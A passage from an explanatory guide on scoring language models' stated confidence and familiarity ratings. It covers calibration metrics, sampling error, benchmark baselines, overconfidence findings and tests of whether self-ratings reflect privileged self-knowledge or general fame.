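AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 132 × 68 = 8,976 such pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 3,960 of them, the same rating in 3,516 and the lower rating in 1,500, so

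AUROC = (3,960 + ½ × 3,516) ÷ 8,976 = 0.64.

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so ratings of 3, 2 and 1 would give the same result as 95%, 80% and 60%.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ratings | 0.20 | 0.2485 | 0.64 |
| Always saying 66% | 0 | 0.2244 | 0.50 |

Two-fifths of the pairs in the example are ties, which limits how well the ratings can separate answers. Real ratings can vary even less. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Claude rated its confidence at 62 out of 100 for more than half of its marks, and its confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors. The GPT model in the same study was slightly more confident when its marks were further off.

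### Scoring ratings from 1 to 10

The ECE and Brier formulas need probabilities, so familiarity ratings can only be scored by their order until someone has measured the model's accuracy at each rating. If a model gets 40% right on topics it rates 7 out of 10, dividing the rating by ten would make the model look 30 points overconfident, even though the 7 wasn't a prediction of 70% accuracy. Asking the model how many of 20 questions it would get right avoids this problem, because an answer of 14 is a prediction of 70%.

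Rank correlation measures how well the order of the ratings matches the order of the test scores. Here are five topics with made-up results:

| Topic | Rating | Score out of 20 | Rank by rating | Rank by score | Difference, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs cycle | 9 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black Death | 8 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Glovers' guilds | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Hanseatic League | 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
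| Tanners' guilds | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For n topics without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. When topics tie, as they often will on a 10-point scale, software assigns each the average of their ranks and calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

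Rank correlation suits the thousand topics because it compares whole topics, and the person has to choose between whole topics. But it doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the model had got ten fewer questions right on every topic, the correlation would still be 0.7, although some scores are too low to drop by ten.

### How much chance affects the scores

A score on a few questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions. If the true share of right answers is θ and the test has n questions, the variance of the measured share is θ(1 − θ)/n. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard formula to plan how many answers people need to check. With 25 questions and 70% right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from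 52% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval would take 100 questions.

A test with 20 or 25 questions per topic therefore can't reliably distinguish a topic at 60% from one at 80%. It can still show a trend across many topics, but the 30 final topics would give only a rough estimate of it. If their rank correlation were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7.

In the 200-answer example, the share right is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain 20 points of overconfidence. The interval for AUROC is about 0.56 to 0.71, which excludes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. But the constant's lead in Brier score, 0.024, has an interval from about −0.005 to 0.053, so a repeat of the test might reverse it. These intervals treat the answers as independent, but the development questions come from only ten topics. A model that misses one question about a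 guild will probably miss others, so the real uncertainty is larger. A common remedy is to draw a set of whole topics at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. Doing this about a thousand times shows how much the score varies.

Chance also makes ECE too high on small tests. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so they can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that rated 25 answers at 70% confidence would still show a gap of about 7 points on average.

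The choice of topics also affects the results. The final test takes six topics from each of five rating bands, but the full list may have far more topics in some bands than in others. Suppose the model gets 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% right in the five bands, from lowest to highest. Its average on the test is 50%. If the bands contain 5%, 10%, 15%, 50% and 20% of the thousand topics, weighting each band's accuracy by its share of the list gives an expected average of 60.5% over the whole list. Taking equal numbers from each band also tends to raise rank correlation, as lists with many extreme cases did for the popularity proxies.

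Choi and colleagues measured how much checking equal numbers of answers from each confidence group worsens an estimate of overall accuracy. GPT-5.5 had answered 8,000 exam questions, 80.5% of them correctly, and they estimated that accuracy using the grades for only 200 answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group and 2.5 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size. Checking equal numbers is still better for the thousand topics, because the person mainly wants to compare the bands.

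### Results that disappear within a topic

A good score over many topics can come entirely from differences between the topics. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the Krebs cycle, gives each answer a confidence rating of 90% and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 about glovers' guilds, rates each answer at 40% and gets 40 right. Over all 200 answers, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.77. Within each topic, the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same rating.

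These ratings would be excellent for deciding which topics need a researcher, but useless to an editor deciding which statements in an article about guilds to check. The pooled score is the relevant one for the person with the thousand topics, who is choosing among topics, but the score within topics matters to anyone who uses confidence to find individual mistakes.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for such differences in 33 models, using 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions in six subject groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects such as law and medicine, and 0.49 on natural science. You couldn't tell from the overall figure that its confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers in natural science.

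The evidence about any single model is weak, however. Half of the subject scores were based on 20 or fewer wrong answers, and when Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern of scores across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other. The scores averaged over all 33 models were more stable, at 0.75 for applied subjects and 0.66 for both natural science and formal reasoning.

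Cacioli's first version also contained a mistake. When the software couldn't find a confidence rating in a reply, it filled in 50. This happened for 980 of gpt-oss-120b's 1,500 answers and lowered the model's AUROC to 0.53, close to guessing. Without the invented ratings, it was 0.80. Researchers should leave missing ratings blank and report how many there were.

Pooling several models causes a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5's averaged 68, but Gemini was slightly more confident when wrong, and Fable was only slightly more confident when right. If one model is more confident and more accurate than another, their pooled score can look good even if neither can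 identify its own mistakes.

### ConfidenceBench and its baseline

Developers' own reports offer little information on how current models score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter of the questions were calculations, a quarter described physical scenes, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right.

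The "calibrated-random" baseline picks one of the four options at random and always gives 25% as its confidence. It is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows those five and the three best models. The last column, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows the score the model would have had if its confidence had always equaled that accuracy.

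| Model | Answers right | Brier score | Always stating its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
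| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random-guessing baseline is harder to beat than it looks. A model that is right 67% of the time and always gives a rating of 67% scores 0.22, which is also worse than the baseline. The random guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and rates its confidence low. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than the random guesser but better than the constant rating in the last column, so their ratings did contain some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat neither, because most of its ratings were either near 25% or above 80% and had little to do with whether it was right.

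The best models beat both baselines easily, though the choice of questions may have helped them. A model can improve its score a lot by giving low ratings to the questions about kiosks and high ratings to the calculations, even if its ratings don't separate its correct calculations from its wrong ones. One volunteer also took the test, with web access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but one person is too few to compare people with models.

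### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses before running them. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

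Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on how hard the questions were. They were mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where nearly all of them did very well. For example, o3 got 98% of the reading questions right but was only 76% sure on average. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% sure but got only 36% right. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which got 97% right, but its confidence was about the same as GPT-4o's, at 82%.

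These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, where only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached, and guesses how old they will be when they die. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, with smaller margins making the question harder.

The researchers grade the answer using US life tables, which give the chance that a person who reaches a given age dies at that age. For each age within the margin, they multiply this chance by the chance of living to that age, then add up the results to get the true probability that the guess falls within the margin. Comparing the stated probability with this one, instead of with the outcome of a single death, avoids most of the sampling error.

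The models' stated probabilities rose with the margin, but not by enough. They averaged 34% with a margin of 1 year and 81% with a margin of 20 years, while the true figures were 10% and 92%. The five reasoning models did much better than the other six, with an average correlation between stated and true probability of 0.94, compared with 0.48.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Another model classified about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as clearly using figures from the tables. The overconfidence on hard questions remained in answers that showed no sign of using the tables.

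People show the same pattern. It occurs whenever confidence only partly follows accuracy, because confidence is then too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. In the extreme case, a model that always says 80% is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are. For the thousand topics, the gap between confidence and accuracy on subjects like the Krebs cycle would probably understate the gap for obscure guilds, which is one more reason to test topics from every band.

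### Results for newer models

Several studies have tested models released since then on very different tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether portraits were photographs or AI images. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success at command-line tasks before starting them. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether texts contained errors such as false claims or contradictions. Choi and colleagues used a range of questions, including exam questions with images.

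Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved math problems in geometric analysis to which it assigned at least a 50% chance of success. The model gave its probability of solving each one and then tried to solve them. The table shows how far its mean stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, in percentage points.

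| Model | Task | Overconfidence (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotting AI portraits | −6 | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting AI portraits | 0 | Kim and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Exam questions with images | 10 | Choi and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, easier set | 13 | *Blind Spots* |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks, harder set | 15 | *Blind Spots* |
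| GPT-6 Sol | Finding errors in texts | 16 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions as an agent | 16 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open problems | 51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

How overconfident a model is depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average in one study and 16 points overconfident in another, and its Ultra version was 51 points overconfident in a third. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in five models built to return a verdict with a probability, where the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model explained 15%.

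Kim and colleagues report that calibration improved markedly between models available in June 2026 and those released in July. The best Brier score fell from 0.098 to Claude Fable 5's 0.070. But Fable 5 judged 183 of the 198 portraits correctly, so if every portrait counts equally, it would also have scored 0.070 by giving 92% confidence every time. Its low score therefore mostly reflects its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.073, and by the same calculation it would have scored 0.083 with a constant rating, so varying its ratings seems to have improved its score a little.

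The open problems are the clearest case of ratings with some discrimination but very poor calibration. Khaitan and colleagues had 87 problems left after removing those that were unclear or already solved. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The AUROC was still 0.71, though with only nine successes the interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The design also favours overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model rates itself likely to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

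Discrimination is usually moderate in other studies too. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 across Cacioli's 33 models. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), it was 0.60 for GPT-5 mini and 0.67 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both had Brier scores above 0.25. Verdicts given with high confidence can also be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

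### What a good score allows

When a model's ECE is low, roughly four in five of the answers it rates at 80% should be right, for questions like those in the test. This lets a reader estimate how many errors a large batch of answers contains, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Ratings with a high AUROC or rank correlation let someone decide what to check first. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done better to start with the 17. But 13 of those 17 attempts failed. Similarly, keeping only the answers rated 95% in the example raises the share that are right from 66% to 75%, but one in four is still wrong, and 42 right answers are discarded.

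None of these scores can show whether 7 is a sensible cut-off. To judge that, the person needs the percentage of right answers on topics rated 7 or higher, the percentage on topics rated below 7, and an uncertainty interval for each. If the model gets 75% right at or above the cut-off and the articles need 95%, even a high rank correlation doesn't justify letting the model write them unaided.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a good score on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The scores also don't show where the ratings come from. If the ratings mostly reflect fame, another model's ratings might predict the model's mistakes just as well.

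## Checking whether a rating reflects this model or general fame

A model can rate topics accurately without using any information about itself. Almost any large model will do well on the Krebs cycle, which is in every biology textbook, and badly on the bylaws of glovers' guilds. If a model rated each topic by its fame, its ratings would therefore correlate well in rank with its own test scores, and about as well with another model's. Fame could also explain why Claude Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings predicted its success at naming authors in Desai and colleagues' study.

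*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates a model's confidence from population difficulty, or how hard a problem is for a group of models. Confidence and population difficulty usually go together, so on most topics you can't tell which one a rating follows. The informative topics are those where this model does better or worse than their fame would suggest.

### The three-predictor check

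The check compares model A's own ratings with two rivals, another model's ratings and a popularity proxy. It needs only a little more work than the test in the previous sections:

1. Take model A's ratings and its test scores on the same topics.
2. Send the same rating request to model B, which should be about as capable as A and come from a different developer. B rates its own knowledge, not A's.
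3. Look up each topic's page views, and use their logarithm so that a few hugely popular topics don't dominate.
4. Measure how well B's ratings and the page views together predict A's scores.
5. Add A's ratings and see how much the prediction improves.

An ordinary regression can do the last two steps. It finds the weighted sum of the predictors that comes closest to A's scores and gives the share of their variation that this sum explains. The table shows two invented outcomes.

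| | A's ratings track only fame | A's ratings contain self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A's scores with A's ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of A's scores with B's ratings | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of A's scores with page views | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of A's ratings with B's ratings | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of A's ratings with page views | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of B's ratings with page views | 0.70 | 0.70 |
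| Variation explained by B's ratings and page views | 37.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation explained after adding A's ratings | 38.6% | 37.3% |

A's ratings alone show a correlation of 0.60 in both columns, but they add about 1 percentage point in the left column and about 16 in the right. With 30 topics, even a column of random numbers would add 2 or 3 points on average, so the gain on the left is no more than chance would produce. A gain of 16 points would rarely happen by chance, though a gain of 5 easily could.

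Both models' ratings should be averaged over the same number of calls, because averaging reduces noise. If A's ratings come from single calls and B's are averages of nine, A's will look worse than they are. A weak measure of popularity can make A's ratings look better than they are. If page views miss much of a topic's fame, A's ratings may track the rest of it and seem to reflect something specific to A. Using ratings from several other models reduces this risk.

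*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) comes close to this check. On each of six benchmarks, the researchers asked one representative model 20 times whether it would get a question right, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with a consensus, the average of single yes-or-no judgments from all the models. The consensus predicted the representative model's correctness better on all but one benchmark, where the two were nearly equal. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used only surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own confidence.

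Asking the model 20 times should have removed most of the noise from its own judgment, so noise probably doesn't explain the result. But a predictor that is worse than the consensus can still add information to it, so the check combines the predictors as well as ranking them.

### NameRank and what models say they know

Li and Shi, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured an entity's fame among models with a score called NameRank, the share of 36 models that recognise it. They asked each model one open question about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, with a short description to rule out namesakes. Another model judged the replies and counted an entity as recognised only if the reply gave at least one specific fact that was true, hard to guess and not in the question. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so fluent guesses rarely counted as recognition.

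Working researchers averaged a NameRank of 0.40, compared with 0.92 for named machine-learning methods. The choice of entity explained 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, compared with 9% for the choice of model. Ratings based purely on fame could therefore predict a lot about what any one model knows.

Page views explained 39% of the variation in NameRank among 258 news events, and citation counts explained about 22% among 603 researchers. A check that used only one of these popularity proxies would miss much of the variation in fame.

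Li and Shi also tested whether models could report what they know. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real and 30 invented entities. Each model had to choose the one it knew more specific facts about, or reply that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. The researchers turned the choices into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every entity a strength, s. Ignoring ties, the chance that entity i beats entity j is

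sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ).

The three rankings were nearly the same, correlating with each other at 0.90 to 0.91, and each correlated with NameRank at 0.53 to 0.61. The paper reports 0.83 for the three combined, but averaging rankings this similar should raise the correlation only to about 0.59, so the 0.83 probably comes from a different calculation or set of entities.

Li and Shi then compared each model's ranking with a score for its own replies and found correlations ranging from −0.09 to +0.04. They conclude that the rankings reflected shared knowledge of what is famous, not the contents of each model's own weights.

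### Whether a narrow range explains the near-zero correlation

The near-zero correlations cover only entities counted as known, meaning that the model's reply scored at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 and wasn't a refusal. Leaving out the unknown names removes the easiest distinctions, much as leaving out the famous names lowered the correlations for popularity proxies.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, and argues that ratings so close to constant can't correlate strongly with correctness. The correlation falls when the real differences shrink and the noise stays the same. A narrow range alone doesn't lower it, since dividing every rating by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

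A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. Let ρ be the correlation over all names, and u the spread of scores among known names divided by the spread among all names. The expected correlation among known names is

ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

The narrower range of scores may have lowered the correlation, but it can't explain nearly all of the drop. If ρ, the correlation across all names, were 0.6 and leaving out the unknown names halved the spread, the correlation would still be 0.35. To bring it down to 0.04, the spread would have to shrink to about a twentieth of its original size, which is implausible when scores can still run from 0.15 to 1. Each model's scores for known names also varied enough to have a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the average score among all the models that knew the name.

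The scores are a bigger problem. They measure how much of a 100- to 200-word reference text a reply covers and how accurate the reply is. A model that knows a researcher through facts missing from the reference gets a low score, and a vague reference is easier to match than a detailed one. Li and Shi say the scores aren't a scale for comparing depth of knowledge across entities. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that models can't tell which names they know best.

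A fairer test uses only the pairs in which the model knew one name and not the other. The models picked the name they knew in 63 to 74% of these pairs and the other name in 9 to 14%, and mostly abstained in the rest. Fame could still explain this, since the known name is usually more famous.

In 109 of the comparisons, however, the name the model didn't know was known to more of the 36 models than the name it did know. A model going by fame would have picked the more widely known name, but the three models did so in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 picked the name it knew in 65% of cases, and the other two did so in 36%. In most of the remaining cases, the models abstained. The sample is small, with only 14 cases for Claude, but the results suggest that the models' reports contain some information about their own knowledge.

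The models also almost never claimed to know invented names. In 684 pairs of an invented name and a known one, they preferred the invented name only once. Their usual mistake was to deny knowing a name they knew.

### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge in models' activations instead of their ratings. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. One probe used a model's activations at the end of each question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. Other probes predicted whether the same model would answer correctly from the activations of a different model given the same question.

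Across all the questions, a model's own activations generally predicted it no better than other models' activations did. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they probably just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe perfectly predicts whether B will be right. The probe will also predict A's result correctly 80% of the time, without using any information about A. On the other 200, where only one model is right, it will always be wrong about A.

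These 200 questions are the disagreement subset. The researchers trained the probes on all kinds of questions and used the subset only for scoring. A probe trained on the subset alone could have learned to detect B's success and predict the opposite.

On this subset, the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this is not five more correct predictions per hundred. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC that the model's own activations closed:

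(own AUC − best outside AUC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUC).

With a 32-billion-parameter model added as another outside source, the AUC gains for the three main models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The largest gain, for Gemma on a trivia dataset, closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies that the AUC rose from about 0.50 to 0.53. The model's own activations therefore added some information, but predictions that used them were still only slightly better than guessing on these questions. These gains are averages over layers, and the gains at the best layer were larger (0.03 to 0.08).

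The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because the subset handicaps outside probes. Whenever the models disagree, any private information in B's activations about B's own success misleads a probe that uses them to predict the other model's success. This handicap can exist only if activations contain information specific to one model, so the finding still supports privileged access.

On the maths problems, the model's own activations gave no advantage even where models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a maths problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can recognise, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model memorised. In line with this, the advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models retrieve facts. Much of what the probes detected was still general familiarity,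 since they kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance when given only the names and nouns in a factual question.

The person with the thousand topics can also use disagreements between the models. They can give model B the same test questions, then subtract B's score from A's and B's rating from A's for each topic. Suppose A rates some topics higher than B, such as tanners' guilds by 3 points. If A also tends to score higher than B on those topics, the ratings contain information about the individual models, because fame affects both models and the subtraction largely cancels it out. This requires another set of answers, but it compares the models directly on the topics where a fame-based rating doesn't help.

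### The dispute over privileged access

Privileged access means that a model has information about its own state that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argued that models can have it. They fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples to predict features of the replies it would give, such as the second character. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model. If both relied only on the training examples, neither should have had a consistent advantage in predicting the first model's replies.

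Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage wasn't just because one model was more capable. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although its training included no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

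Binder and colleagues suggest that a model briefly simulates its reply and then reports the feature it was asked to predict. This would explain why the method failed for long replies, such as when a model had to predict the main character's name in a story it would write. If so, the ability may not extend to familiarity ratings, because a model can't simulate its answers to every possible question about guilds before producing a single number. Self-prediction had no advantage for some short replies either. When the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

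Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. Its advantage over a very different model could therefore come from this similarity rather than from access to its own state. The fair comparison is with a nearly identical model, so their 21 open models included some that differed only in their random starting weights.

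"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" measured how much more probability each model assigned to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one, then asked the model which was better. If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Instead, the match depended on how similar two models were, with no extra benefit when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

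The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were poor at self-prediction before training. Perhaps models can learn privileged access but mostly don't use it by default. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better on their tests.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan proposed that a report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied that anyone who read the sentence could make the same inference. They would call a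 report introspective only if the process that produced it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote either a factual or a "crazy" sentence and then judged their own temperature. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. But temperature is an unusually hard test because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can detect it only through the tokens already picked. Knowledge of a topic, such as a guild, is instead stored in the weights that produce the rating.

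Lindsey accepts that a model may predict its own behaviour, but prefers to call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. For someone using ratings, the term matters less than whether a model's own rating predicts something that another model's rating doesn't.

Newer results conflict on whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. They did equally well at both, which suggests no privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models, though it didn't carry over easily between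 tasks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that one popular kind of test, in which models learn to label their own activations, can't establish privileged access. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show how both kinds of result could arise. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, such as how much each cares about the noise of a washing machine. Partway through training, the model's choices were already good, but the preferences it reported correlated only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. With more training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.83. A model can therefore use information well before it can report it, and may later become able to report it without being trained to.

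### Popularity and confident mistakes

Fame can also make a model confident in a wrong answer. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many languages Wikipedia covers it in, and the link between the entity in a question and an answer by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

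When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset. For example, it might name a better-known director. Models were also generally more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when the answer was popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question. Confidence here is the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a rating the model stated. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

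Ni and colleagues then used confidence, the number of shared articles, or both to judge whether each answer was right. The table shows how often these judgments were correct, averaged over the models.

| Evidence | Films | Songs | Basketball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Shared articles | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Both | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% | 82.6% |

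Popularity was the better predictor for films and songs, and confidence was better for birthplaces, which few articles mention together with the player. On average, the two together predicted better than either alone. Adding the number of shared articles to confidence raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. When the models estimated that number themselves, the average was only 78.2%, so real counts were more useful.

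### When tracking fame is enough

Ratings that fail the three-predictor check can still be useful. The person with the thousand topics wants to know which ones need a researcher, and if the famous topics are the ones the model gets right, it doesn't matter whether the ratings come from self-knowledge. Models can also rate topics that have no Wikipedia article and so no page views.

Ratings that reflect general fame are little help in choosing between models. If models A and B both rate topics by fame, they will rank glovers' guilds in about the same place, even if one knows far more about guilds. The ratings may also stay the same when a developer trains a new version on legal history, even though its answers improve.

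Fame-based ratings also fail when a subject's fame doesn't match how well the model has learned about it. Li and Shi give the example of a website for tracking American visa appointments, which had a peak audience of nearly a million but which only 39% of the models recognised. Users told each other what it did but seldom used its name, so little text mentioned it. Conversely, few people might read about a medieval guild that the model learned well from a thorough history. A fame-based rating would send that guild to a researcher unnecessarily.

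The more serious mistake is giving a high rating to a famous topic whose details are obscure. A model may rate the Black Death 9 because everyone has heard of it, then give a better-known town's death toll when asked about a particular town. Neither B's rating nor the page views would reveal this, since both would also be high. Measuring how often it happens requires asking the model about such details.

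## Ratings of how new an idea is

A novelty rating is harder to test than the ratings discussed so far, because it is a claim about everything other people have published. Suppose the person with the thousand topics thinks of estimating medieval leather prices from the fines that glovers' guilds charged for bad work, and a model rates the idea's novelty 9 out of 10. If a historian in Leipzig already did this in a 1974 dissertation, the idea isn't new, even if it is unfamiliar to the model.

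### New to the model and new to the world

An idea that is new to the world is almost always new to the model too, because a model can hardly have trained on something nobody has written down. But an idea that is new to the model may already have been written down, for example in a dissertation that exists only on paper in one library, or in a paper that came out after training ended.

A model's ratings can't reliably show whether an idea is new even to that model, because a single document changes the weights only slightly. To rate an old idea as old, the model must have been trained on the earlier work, retained it, and matched the idea to it despite different wording. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 70%, the model catches only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39% of old ideas, even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

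A model's failure to recall earlier work on an idea is weak evidence that none exists, because models recall none for most old ideas as well as for nearly all new ones.

### What a "novel" verdict is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 ideas are new, and a model calls 95% of the new ideas and 60% of the old ones novel. Someone then searches the literature for every idea the model called novel. They identify 80% of the old ideas in this group and never mistake a new idea for an old one.

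| | New ideas | Old ideas | Share new |
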